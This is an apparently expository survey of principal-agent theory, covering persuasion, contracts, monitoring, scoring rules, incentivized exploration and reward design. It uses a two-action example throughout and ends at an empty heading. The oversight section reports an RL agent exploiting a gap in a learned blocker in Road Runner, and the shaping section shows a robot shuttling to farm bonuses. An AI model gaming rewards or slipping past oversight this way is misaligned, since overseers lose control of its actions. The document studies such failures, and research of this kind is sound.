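Bénabou and Tirole prove that a higher bonus makes the agent more likely to do the task now but lowers its opinion of the task. If the principal later withdraws the bonus, the agent will be less willing to do the task than if she had never offered one. Tom Sawyer uses the same logic in reverse when he makes other boys pay to whitewash his fence, which convinces them that the work is fun. The model also fits an experiment in which students who had been paid to work on a puzzle played with it less in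 their free time than unpaid students did, though there are other possible explanations, such as the reward distracting people from the task itself.

The result also holds when the principal knows the agent's chance of success instead of the task's cost. But a bonus is a bad sign to the agent only if the principal knows more than the agent and is more inclined to pay one when the prospects are poor. The two-action example fails the second condition, because a principal who knows that A is bad would rather pay no bonus and have the agent choose B.

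### Committing to a disclosure rule

Now suppose that the principal wants A whatever the truth, and the agent knows this. The agent still cares about success and A's cost, as in the original example. The agent learns nothing when the principal says that A is good, because she would say so in either case. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that she can still influence a fully rational agent if she commits in advance to a rule for what she will disclose.

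For example, she could commission a test of A and promise to publish the result. Suppose that a good A always passes and a bad A passes with probability 5/7. A then passes with probability

5/12 + 7/12 × 5/7 = 5/6

Half of these passes come from a good A, so after a pass the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the higher success rate. It then values A at 40, the same as B, and takes A because the principal prefers it. After a fail, it knows A is bad and takes B.

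| What the agent learns | Probability that it takes A | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only her bare word | 0 | 40 |
| The whole truth | 5/12 | 52.5 |
| The result of the test | 5/6 | 40 |

The agent takes A five times out of six, even though it knows that A is probably bad. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example, a judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, but a prosecutor who designs the investigation gets her to convict 60 per cent.

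Bayes' rule requires only that the agent's posteriors average to its prior, and here they do, since 5/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 0 = 5/12. The principal therefore maximizes how often the agent is just confident enough to take A, and balances this by making the agent certain in all other cases that A is bad. The agent gains nothing from the test, because a pass leaves it indifferent and a fail leads it to take B, which it would have taken without the test. If the principal shared the agent's objective, it would tell the agent the whole truth.

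The best test also leaves no margin for error. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both parties have the same prior. If the agent's prior for a good A were 1/3 instead of 5/12, passing the test would raise it only to 7/17, about 0.41, and the agent would never take A. Convincing proof of whether A is good would work for any agent that hadn't ruled out a good A.

She also has to keep her promise if A fails, when she would rather say that it passed. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that such a commitment is realistic when the law requires disclosure or when researchers have to register a trial before it starts. The commitment doesn't have to be complete. In an experiment that Frechette (2017) describes, the sender's original plan determines the message with some fixed probability, and otherwise she can secretly revise it. Under this arrangement, the principal in the two-action example could still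 get A chosen with probability 5/6 as long as her plan was binding at least 2/7 of the time.

Titova finds that a sender who can't commit may do just as well as one who can, if she has evidence that the receiver can verify. Suppose A can be bad in seven equally likely ways, and the principal has documents that rule out the first two whenever A is bad in neither of them. She can show the documents if A is good or if it is bad in one of the other five ways. The agent then believes A is good with probability 1/2 and takes it, which again happens with probability 5/6.

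### Designing information and pay together

A principal who can both inform and pay the agent may need to do both. Suppose again that the agent cares only about its pay and A's extra cost, and that the principal keeps the value of success. Information alone doesn't help, because without a bonus the agent always takes B and the principal earns 40. A bonus fixed before she learns about A doesn't help either, because it would have to be 200. But if she reveals whether A is good and offers a bonus of 25 only when it is, she earns 60 with probability 5/12 and 40 otherwise, an average of 48.3.

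Castiglioni and Chen (2024), in *Hiring for An Uncertain Task*, study how hard it is to compute the best combination in general. Only the principal sees the facts that determine the outcome distributions. Before she sees them, she commits to a rule for what she will tell the agent and to one of three kinds of payment:

- **An ambiguous contract** makes pay depend on facts that the agent can't see, as when a lost-property notice promises "a generous reward".
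- **A menu** attaches a different contract to each message.
- **A single contract** sets the same payments whatever the message.

A fast algorithm can find an ambiguous contract as close to optimal as the principal likes, although an exactly optimal one may not exist. Unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false, no fast algorithm can do the same for every menu or single-contract problem, so these simpler contracts are harder to optimize in the worst case. But if the principal pays the agent a fixed share of the value it produces, fast algorithms can get as close to optimal as she likes with either a menu or a single contract.

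In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the principal never needs to tell the agent more than which action to take. Castiglioni and Chen show that this is still true for single and ambiguous contracts. They show that it can fail for menus, even with only two actions, two outcomes and three possible sets of facts, because the principal may want to recommend the same action in two messages that come with different pay.

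A principal can also gain by being vague about pay. *Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023) describes a firm with two equal divisions, where each dollar of bonus costs the firm four times as much in one division as in the other. An employee who meets the target is worth 1 to the firm. If the firm tells each division its own bonus, the most profitable bonuses are 1/3 in the expensive division and 4/3 in the cheap one. The firm does better by telling all employees that the bonus will be 1/4 for half of them and 2 for the other half, and then paying the larger bonus in the cheap division. This raises its profit per employee from about 0.58 to about 0.60. The gain depends on employees not working out who will get which bonus. It also shrinks towards zero as they become more averse to risk, because the firm has to compensate them for the uncertainty.

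More recent work also considers information that is sold or costly to produce. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), an informed sender offers her messages in return for a share of the receiver's reward. If the agent in the two-action example kept the value of success, learning the whole truth would raise its expected value from 40 to 52.5, so it would give up as much as 24 per cent of its reward to learn it. *A General Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2026) includes an example in which the principal chooses how precise the information is, how much to disclose and what to pay. Greater precision costs her more, so it may not be worth producing any information.

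## What must the principal monitor?

A principal can monitor the outcomes, the agent's actions and the agent's forecasts. In the two-action example, the outcomes would show her that the job succeeds about 40 per cent of the time. After ten jobs with only four successes, she could be almost sure that the agent isn't taking A, since A does that badly less than 1 per cent of the time. Watching the action would show her at once that the agent takes B. But she would have to ask for its forecast to learn that it puts A's chance of success at 0.45.

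### Signals about the action

Suppose again that the agent cares only about its pay and A's extra cost of 10. The principal can't see the action directly, but she has a monitor that always reports A when the agent takes A, and reports A half the time when the agent takes B, whether or not the job succeeds. She can attach a bonus to success, to a report of A, or to both together. The table shows what she earns if she offers the smallest bonus that makes the agent take A.

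| When she pays the bonus | Agent puts A at 0.8 | Agent puts A at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| The job succeeds | 60 | −80 |
| The monitor reports A | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 66.7 | 48 |

If the agent's beliefs are correct, the monitor and the outcome are equally useful separately and more useful together. A success with a report of A is stronger evidence of A than either alone, so a bonus of 16.7 is enough.

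Holmstrom proves a general version of this, known as the informativeness principle. An extra signal allows a contract that is better for both parties if and only if it adds information about the action to what the outcome already reveals. Let *f*(*x*, *y*, *a*) be the probability of outcome *x* and signal *y* when the agent takes action *a*. The signal adds nothing if

*f*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*)

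because the action then makes no difference to the signal once the outcome is known. A customer who complains whenever the job fails, and never otherwise, is a signal of this kind. A signal that does add information is worth using however noisy it is, provided it costs nothing to collect and use. In Holmstrom's example of the machine repairman, the machine may also stop because of a part he doesn't control. The owner should find out which part failed and, for the same running time, pay him more if it was the part outside his control.

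Holmstrom's proof assumes that the agent is risk-averse and that both parties agree on what each action leads to. The agent in the table is risk-neutral, but the principal can't charge it a fee, so better evidence still saves her money. When the agent is mistaken (last column), a bonus for success has to be 200, but a bonus for a report of A can stay at 20, because the agent's doubts about A no longer affect its pay. Adding the outcome to the contract now costs the principal 12.

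*Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies principals who see only a signal about the action. If the monitor mistakes B for A with probability *m*, the bonus has to be 10/(1 − *m*), which is 10 with a perfect monitor, 20 with the one above, and 40 with one that mistakes B for A three times in four. At 40, the principal does no better than if she let the agent take B. A more precise monitor saves her money by reducing the agent's pay, so the agent would prefer a monitor that is only just good enough for her to use.

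### Why did the agent choose B?

A principal who sees the action and knows that A is better than B can pay the agent for choosing A, whatever its reason for preferring B. But then she has to make every decision herself, which she delegated to avoid. To trust the agent with its next decision, she needs to know why it chose B, and she can't learn that from the action alone, even if she observes it perfectly.

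The mistaken agent takes B, and so does the earlier agent that has correct beliefs but dislikes the extra work and counts its cost as 50 instead of 10. Both want the job to succeed. The principal can tell them apart by raising the value of success from 100 to 150.

| | A at 100 | B at 100 | A at 150 | B at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken agent | 35 | 40 | 57.5 | 60 |
| Agent that dislikes the work | 30 | 40 | 70 | 60 |

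The agent that dislikes the work switches to A because it knows that A is much more likely to succeed and the larger prize now outweighs the effort. The mistaken agent still takes B because it believes A and B are almost equally likely to succeed.

This test works only because the principal has narrowed the possibilities to these two agents. An agent that believes A will succeed with probability *p*, and counts the cost *w* times, switches to A when success is worth 10*w*/(*p* − 0.4). The mistaken agent switches at 200, but so would an agent with correct beliefs that counted the cost eight times. To tell those two apart, the principal needs a choice that doesn't depend on beliefs about A. She could offer a guaranteed payment for extra work of the same kind, which the mistaken agent would do for 10 and the other only for 80. Once she knows *w*, she can calculate *p* from the value at which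 the agent switches to A.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists try to infer what people want from what they do. They explain that choices alone don't determine a person's rewards and beliefs, so researchers have to fix one to find the other. One study they cite recovers professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve by assuming that the server only wants to win the game and restricting the form the beliefs can take. Conversely, an observer who knows how an agent thinks its actions lead to outcomes can find its rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two sufficiently different environments.

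These methods assume that, apart from some random variation, the agent chooses the action it believes best serves its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases and false beliefs. They show that for any reward function and any pattern of behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, an agent that always takes B may want success and misjudge A. It may also want exactly the opposite, misjudge A in the same way, and always choose the action it expects to serve its goal worst. Or it may want nothing and take B by reflex.

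Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the stranger explanations are not more complicated than the others, so a preference for simplicity does not rule them out. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, and "it just takes B" is shorter than any account of goals and biases. More observation does not necessarily help, because their argument still holds when the observer can predict everything the person will do. They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. The principal's test with the larger prize relies on one such assumption, that the agent takes whichever action it values more. It also relies on the agent not behaving differently because it knows it is being tested.

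An observer can mistake an agent's belief for an objective even when it assumes the agent is sensible. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. She wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers the clip in which it moves left. A learning system that assumes her beliefs are correct will conclude that she likes the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by the rewards in it plus a separate estimate of the reward she expects afterwards. The estimate then absorbs her mistake, and the system still learns that she wants the treasure. They prove that this works if all her preferences between clips follow from a single set of beliefs about the future, even if those beliefs are false.

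### Asking for forecasts

The principal can also ask each agent how likely A is to succeed. If both are honest, the mistaken agent will answer 0.45 and the one that dislikes the work will answer 0.8.

The principal can give an agent a reason to be honest by paying it according to a scoring rule, which sets a payment for each combination of forecast and outcome. The rule is proper if the agent can never expect to earn more by misreporting its belief. Under the quadratic rule, a common example, an agent that reports a probability *r* of success receives 100 × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] after a success and 100 × [1 − *r*²] after a failure.

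| Report by an agent that believes 0.45 | Payment after success | Payment after failure | Payment it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 69.75 | 79.75 | 75.25 |
| 0.80 | 96 | 36 | 63 |

An agent that believes *p* expects a payment of 100 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²]. The report *r* affects only the last term, so a false report lowers the expected payment by 100 × (*r* − *p*)², which here is 100 × 0.35² = 12.25.

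The principal needs a result from A to score a forecast about A, but neither agent is taking A. If she has records of earlier trials of A, she can score the forecast against a randomly chosen one that the agent hasn't seen.

An agent with a stake in the principal's decision still has a clear incentive to lie, as *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out. Suppose the agent that dislikes the work knows that the principal will make it take A if its forecast is 0.5 or higher. Avoiding A is worth 40 − 30 = 10 to it. Reporting 0.49 instead of 0.8 costs it 100 × 0.31² = 9.61, so it lies and looks like an honest agent with a false belief. If the principal doubles the payments, the lie costs 19.22, which is more than 10, so the agent tells the truth.

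Risk aversion is another reason to misreport. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe an analyst who believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.75 earns the analyst 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 earns 75 either way, which a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer. In the two-action example, an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its pay, and which has no other income, would report about 0.70 for A when it believes 0.8. The principal could then think the agent less confident in A than it is. She can avoid this by using the score to set the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a score of 70 gives a 70 per cent chance. Any agent that wants the prize will then want the highest expected score, however cautious it is.

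A proper rule can also leave the agent with too little reason to find out the truth. Suppose the agent in the two-action example could study A and learn whether its success rate is 0.8 or 0.2. Either answer would raise the agent's expected score under the quadratic rule from 75.25 to 84, so it would do the study only if the cost were below 8.75. The principal could instead let the agent choose between two bets, one paying 100 if A succeeds and the other 81.8 if A fails. Each bet is worth 45 to the agent before the study, but the result would let it pick the better bet and expect 71.5, so it would spend up to 26.5 on the study. Liu and Saona show that when payments have an upper and a lower limit, a rule of this form gives both risk-neutral and risk-averse agents the strongest incentive to learn. However, the principal learns from the agent's choice only whether the agent now thinks A's chance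 of success is above or below 0.45.

### Do the forecasts come true?

A calibration check compares an agent's forecasts with results. The agent is calibrated if about 40 per cent of the jobs it gives a 40 per cent chance of success do succeed, and the same holds for every other probability it uses.

The mistaken agent passes this check because every day it forecasts a 0.4 probability that B will succeed, and B succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Its only false forecast is about A, which it never tries, so the principal has no results to compare with that forecast.

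Even if the agent tries both actions, the principal has to check its forecasts for each one separately, because pooled results can hide errors. Suppose the agent takes A and B equally often and forecasts a 0.6 chance of success every time. Overall, 60 per cent of the jobs succeed, so its forecasts are calibrated, although it is wrong about both actions and sees no difference between them. Ten trials of A would usually be revealing, since an action with a true success rate of 0.45 has less than a 3 per cent chance of succeeding eight or more times.

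Scoring rules have the same limitation when the principal can score only the action she ends up taking. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example with two actions, in which the forecaster correctly gives the worse action a 0.25 chance of a certain result and falsely gives the better one 0.2. The decision maker takes the worse action, and the results match the forecast. The forecaster misreports the better action because it earns a higher score when the worse one is taken. The paper proves that under a proper rule of this kind, forecasts about the other actions can affect the payment only by influencing which action is chosen. So no such rule can guarantee that a false forecast about an untried action lowers the forecaster's payment.

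### When should the principal step in?

If a wrong action would do irreversible damage, the principal has to catch it before the agent carries it out. She therefore has to monitor the agent's proposed actions, because she would see the outcomes too late.

Checking everything is expensive. Holmstrom writes that the principal can save money by investigating the agent's action only after a bad result, or by checking at random. If a check reveals the action exactly and she can impose large penalties, even very rare checks will make the agent take the action she wants. The agent that dislikes the work gains 10 by taking B, so a fine of 100 and a check on one job in ten are enough to stop it.

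Random checks backed by fines work by deterrence, and an agent can't be deterred from a mistake it doesn't know it is making. An electrician who wrongly believes that a shortcut is safe doesn't expect to be fined for it. Checking one job in ten will catch only a tenth of his shortcuts, however large the fine. A principal who suspects false beliefs rather than disloyalty therefore needs to check more often or target the checks better.

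How many checks she should buy depends on how much loss each one prevents. Suppose the electrician plans the shortcut in 1 job out of 100, and each shortcut has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a fire that costs 1,000,000. Each shortcut then has an expected cost of 1,000, so checking every plan in advance would save an average of 10 per job. Now suppose she can use a quick look at the paperwork to flag 5 jobs in 100, and these include 90 per cent of the shortcuts. A full check saves an average of 180 on a flagged job and about 1 on any other. If a full check costs 5, she should check only the flagged jobs.

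In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of oversight on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. Such a system normally learns to avoid a disaster only by causing it or something like it. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a system learn to play Atari games and blocked any move that would have led to a "catastrophe", such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The system also received a penalty for each blocked move. A second program, the blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking.

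Without oversight, the systems caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker seemed to work until the system had played 16 million frames. The system then learned to score more by waiting in the top corner of the screen to be killed and repeating the level, and the blocker didn't detect the danger there.

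Systems that were penalised for bad moves but not blocked from making them never completely stopped. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Even after the system had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent can evidently forget an outcome distribution it has learned, so a principal can't always stop monitoring once the agent's behaviour looks right.

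Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost of oversight as

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the blocker

In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the system had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations, so training the blocker on it would have taken 110 days. A more careful agent therefore takes longer to learn from, because the overseer must watch more good decisions to see each bad one. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate was at least a year.

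They also chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. In Pong, by contrast, the decisive error can come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. To prevent that error, an overseer has to foresee where a harmless-looking move will lead, so she needs accurate beliefs about outcomes herself.

Later work, much of it on robots, uses interventions as training data as well as for protection. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such methods. One penalizes the robot at the moment a person takes over, so that it can learn even if the person's correction is poor. Another stores human corrections as examples to learn from. *UniIntervene++* observes that a person generally still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and choose the correction. It instead has a second learned agent decide when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control, and keeps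 human takeover as a backstop. This could save much of the human time that Saunders and colleagues worried about, but the second agent may also have false beliefs, and a person has to notice when it fails to step in.

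## How can the principal guide the agent's learning?

The principal can pay the agent to try an action it undervalues, and stop paying once the agent values the action enough to choose it unpaid. In the two-action example, the greedy agent values A at 35 and B at 40, so a subsidy of 5 is just enough to make it try A once. If the trial succeeds, the agent's estimate of A's chance of success rises from 0.45 to 0.64, and it keeps taking A without a subsidy. If the trial fails, the estimate drops to 0.29, and the principal has to pay about 21 for the next trial. A's true chance of success is 0.8, so the first trial is four times as likely to succeed as to fail.

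| Results of A so far | Agent's estimate for A | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|
| One more success than failure | 0.64 | 0 |
| Equal numbers | 0.45 | 5 |
| One more failure than success | 0.29 | 20.9 |
| Two more failures | 0.23 | 27.4 |
| Three more failures | 0.21 | 29.3 |

The subsidy never reaches 30, because the agent never values A below 10. A is truly worth 30 more than B in every round, so on average the principal gains more from each subsidized round than she spends on it. If she always offers the smallest subsidy that works, she will pay for about 2.2 trials on average and spend about 21 in total, however long the job goes on. Without help, the agent would lose 30 in every round.

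If she pays for only the first trial, there is still a 60 per cent chance that the agent takes A forever. That trial has to succeed, which has probability 0.8, and after that the number of failures must never reach the number of successes, which has probability 3/4.

These figures apply if the principal can see which action the agent takes and the agent infers nothing from the offer. If she could see only whether the job succeeded, she would have to reward success instead. An agent that already values success at 100 would try A only if she offered another 100 for success, and the first trial would cost her 80 on average.

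### A budget for exploration

Many principals deal with a stream of agents who each act once. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) gives the example of an online shop that sells many similar cameras. The shop wants more reviews of the cameras that have few, because one of them may be the best. Each customer buys only one camera and prefers whichever has the best reviews so far, so the shop may need to offer a discount on the others.

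Frazier and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing exploration*, worked out how much such a principal has to spend. Each round of their model goes as follows:

1. Everyone sees the results so far and has the same posterior for every action.
2. The principal offers a payment for taking a particular action.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward, counting the payment.
4. Everyone sees the result.

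The principal knows no more about the actions than the agents do and differs from them only in caring about later rounds. An agent who acts once behaves just like a greedy agent who acts repeatedly, so the same payments work on both.

Frazier and colleagues analyse a simple policy. In each round, the principal lets the agent choose freely with a fixed probability. Otherwise, she works out which action a far-sighted planner would choose and pays the agent enough to take it. The payment is the difference between the highest expected reward of any action and the expected reward of the planner's choice.

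Let *γ* be the weight of each round relative to the one before, and let the "best possible reward" be what she could expect if she chose every action herself. She can guarantee a share *ρ* of that reward, while spending at most a share *b* of it, whenever

√*b* + √(1 − *ρ*) > √*γ*

This is very nearly the best guarantee that any policy can give. The table shows the budget for *γ* = 0.9.

| Share of the best possible reward | Budget needed, as a share of the same reward |
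|---|---|
| 10% | none |
| 50% | just under 6% |
| 75% | just over 20% |
| 90% | just over 40% |
| 100% | just over 90% |

The principal can get the first half of the reward with a small budget, but the last tenth takes more than all the rest combined. These budgets have to cover the worst possible set of actions, and many problems need far less. In the two-action example, where the principal already knows that A is good, her subsidies of about 21 are 3 per cent of the 700 that A would earn with the same weight on later rounds.

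The formula assumes that a pound of payment is worth the same to everyone. Han and colleagues let agents value money differently, since a professional photographer may refuse a discount that would persuade an amateur to accept a worse camera. They find that the principal's guarantee improves the more she can tell about how much each agent values money, for example from past purchases. They also report that payments cannot get agents to take the best actions if the principal sees only the reward, not the action. A funding agency faces this problem when it can't tell whether a scientist reached a result through an ambitious plan or by chance.

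### Recommending instead of paying

A principal who controls what agents know can sometimes get them to explore without paying them. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) mentions the navigation service Waze, whose president admitted that it sometimes sends drivers down a road because it has no information about that road. A driver follows the advice because it is usually good, and can't tell when it is an experiment.

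The model has two actions, each with a fixed reward that nobody knows at first. Agents arrive one at a time, know their place in the queue, and see nothing that happened before. The principal sees everything and recommends an action to each agent. Agents know the rule she uses to choose recommendations, so she has to pick a rule whose recommendations each agent will still want to follow.

In one example, the first action's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 5, and the second's anywhere from −5 to 5. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first agent takes the first action. If the principal published the result, the second agent would try the other action only if the first was worth less than 0. Otherwise every later agent would also take the first action, even if the second was better.

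Suppose she instead keeps the result secret and recommends the second action whenever the first was worth 1 or less. The second agent can then infer only that the first action is worth something between −1 and 1, which is 0 on average. The second action is also worth 0 on average, so the agent is willing to follow her advice.

The third agent will accept an even riskier recommendation. She recommends the second action to it in two cases:

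- The second agent has tried it and found it better than the first. This happens one time in six, and the third agent then gains about 2.53 by following the advice.
- The second agent hasn't tried it, and the first action is worth between 1 and some limit. The third agent then loses on average, because it is the experiment.

The third agent can't tell the cases apart, so it follows the advice as long as the expected gain of 2.53/6, or 0.42, is at least as large as the expected loss. The principal can therefore set the limit as high as about 2.46. Later agents gain more from the first case, so she can raise the limit until it covers every possible value.

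| Agent | Is the first to try the second action if the first is worth |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 |
| 6 | 4.45 to 5 |

Kremer and colleagues put the third agent's limit at 3.23 and have the fourth agent cover everything above it. The table's figures differ because they are calculated from the condition the paper states for an agent to follow advice. With either set of figures, only a few agents might have to experiment. Every agent after them gets the better action, which is worth 2.6 on average. Later agents would average about 2.25 if results were published and 2 if they had no information.

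Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of agents who explore is limited, however many agents there are, so the average loss per agent shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the queue. If agents know nothing about their place in the queue, the principal can do as well as if she could give orders. If she also has money, Kremer and colleagues argue that she should spend it all on persuading the second agent, because the results help her persuade everyone after.

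The method works only if agents believe that the usual action might have turned out badly. If that action could never be worth less than the alternative's average, an agent told to take the alternative would know that the recommendation was an experiment and would refuse. The two-action example has this problem, because everyone knows that B is worth 40 on average, which is more than the agent's 35 for A, and no result from B could change that. A principal who knew no more about A than the agent did would have to pay for the first trial of A. If she knows that A is good, she can tell the agent, but this helps only if the agent believes her.

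When results are random, as they are for A and B, the principal needs several trials of each action. Kremer and colleagues extend their method to this case and show that it comes close to the best possible, though they leave the exact optimum open. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the guarantees for such methods contain constants that can be arbitrarily large, depending on the agents' prior. In the worst case, the losses also grow exponentially with the number of actions. A method that is sure to work eventually can therefore take far too long.

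### When the principal is learning too

To offer the smallest subsidy that works, the principal must know how much the agent's values for the actions differ. If she doesn't, she can find out by making offers. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who begins with no knowledge of what each action is worth to the agent or to herself. The agent knows exactly what each action is worth to it and always takes the best one, counting any payment. The principal sees the agent's action and her own reward.

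Their algorithm has two stages:

1. For each action, she searches for the smallest payment that makes the agent take it. She offers the midpoint of the possible range, and the agent's response tells her which half to keep. For a job of 1,000 rounds, she makes ten offers per action, which narrows the range to about a thousandth of its original width.
2. She adds a tiny margin to each payment so that the agent is never indifferent. She then lets any standard learning algorithm choose which action to pay for, counting each action's value as her reward minus the payment.

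The search relies on the agent's values staying the same, but they change in the two-action example. The smallest subsidy for A is 5 before the first trial and either 0 or 21 after it, so the agent's answer to one offer may be out of date by the next.

*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) studies an agent that is also learning. The agent estimates each action's value by averaging its own past results from that action, then takes the action with the highest estimate plus payment. The principal knows this rule but doesn't see the agent's results or estimates. Her algorithm gradually drops the actions that seem worst for her. Unlike most algorithms of this kind, it still has the agent take a dropped action occasionally, which makes it easier to find the right payment later.

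Liu and Ratliff also consider an agent that sometimes takes an action at random, or for reasons of its own, with a probability that falls over time. The principal can then misread a random choice as a response to her offer. To reduce this risk, they have the principal repeat the search several times, test the resulting payments, and use the middle answer when deciding which actions to drop.

These papers measure success by the principal's regret, which is how much less she earned than she would have by always offering the best payment. The table compares how fast regret grows with the number of rounds *T*. The last column ignores constants, logarithms and the number of actions, so it is useful only for comparing rows.

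| What the agent does | Total regret grows like | Average regret after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its own values, never explores (Scheid and colleagues) | *T*^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| Estimates its values, never explores (Liu and Ratliff) | *T*^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| Estimates its values, sometimes explores (Liu and Ratliff) | *T*^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| Knows its own values, sometimes explores (best earlier method) | *T*^(11/12) | 0.32 |
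| Knows its own values, sometimes explores (Liu and Ratliff) | *T*^(1/2) | 0.001 |

An agent that is merely ignorant therefore costs the principal hardly more in the long run than one that knows what it prefers. But Liu and Ratliff measure her regret against the best payments she could have offered given the agent's estimates at the time. Suppose that getting the agent to try A once more would cost her 21, and that A were worth only 15 more to her than B. Letting the agent take B would then count as zero regret in every round, even if paying for a few trials of A would have permanently corrected the agent's belief. Low regret in this sense means that her payments are close to the best possible given the agent's beliefs, but an agent with better beliefs might have been worth more to her.

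### Changing the rewards

For an artificial agent, the principal may be able to rewrite the reward function. Policy teaching is the problem of finding the smallest change to the rewards that produces the behaviour she wants, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state the agent might reach. Zhang and Parkes (2008) studied the case where the principal pays for the changes. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) instead let the principal forbid certain actions and leave the rest to the agent. The agent may adopt any policy within a margin *ε* of the best under the new rewards, so she must choose rewards for which all such policies avoid the forbidden actions.

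Suppose the designer wants to rule out B in the two-action example, and treats the agent's values, 35 for A and 40 for B, as its rewards. For A to beat B by a margin of 1, she could raise A by 6, to 41. But she also wants to keep the change small, and Banihashem and colleagues measure its size by the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each reward. Raising A by 3, to 38, and lowering B by 3, to 37, gives the same margin with a change of √(9 + 9), or about 4.2, instead of 6.

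They prove that when actions don't affect which state comes next, the designer does best to lower the rewards of the tempting actions to a common level and raise the reward of the best permitted action just above it. When actions do affect later states, the number of permitted policies can be enormous. Finding even an approximately optimal change to the rewards is then NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it in every case unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

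Changing the rewards this way makes the agent choose A but gives it no information about A. If the agent then learns from the results, the change becomes unnecessary. Otherwise, the designer has to keep the altered rewards, which may lead the agent to choose the wrong action when the task changes.

In reward shaping, the designer adds rewards along the way so that an agent learning by trial and error gets feedback sooner. Suppose a customer is two steps from the depot, by way of a checkpoint, and a delivery robot earns 100 for reaching the customer. The robot gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before. If it starts by moving at random, it may take a long time to find the customer. With a bonus of 27 for arriving at the checkpoint, it would learn earlier that it was on the right track.

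But the bonus also changes what is best for the robot. Delivering the parcel is now worth 27 + 0.9 × 100 = 117. If the robot instead shuttles between the depot and the checkpoint forever, it collects 27 on every second step, which is worth 27/(1 − 0.9²), or about 142. Because shuttling is worth more, the robot will never deliver anything once it has learned the task well.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds

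*γ*Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. If the checkpoint has a potential of 30 and everywhere else has 0, the robot gets 0.9 × 30 = 27 for arriving at the checkpoint and loses 30 when it leaves. Delivering is now worth 27 + 0.9 × (100 − 30) = 90, exactly what it was worth without any additions. Shuttling is worth nothing, because each bonus of 27 is followed by a loss of 30 that also weighs 27.

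The same cancellation happens on every path. With states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the added rewards come to

[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀)

If the potentials are bounded and equal zero wherever the task ends, all but the first cancel. The total then depends only on where the agent starts, so it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and does not change how the policies rank.

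This holds whatever the probabilities of moving between states are, including the ones the agent wrongly believes in. An agent that plans ahead using false beliefs will therefore choose the same policy with or without shaping, so shaping could not make it prefer A in the two-action example. Shaping could help an agent that hasn't worked out the whole plan, because a reward now can tempt it to try something whose benefits come later. A shortsighted agent counts the 27 it receives now but overlooks that it will be taken back later.

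Shaping also depends on the designer choosing useful potentials. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) considers a teacher who knows the best policy and designs rewards that help the learner reach it faster. In one version the teacher sets the rewards once, and in another the teacher keeps adjusting them to what the learner currently does. A principal who knows the true outcome distributions is in a similar position, but designing rewards this way helps only if the agent is still willing to learn.

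### Agents with a learning guarantee

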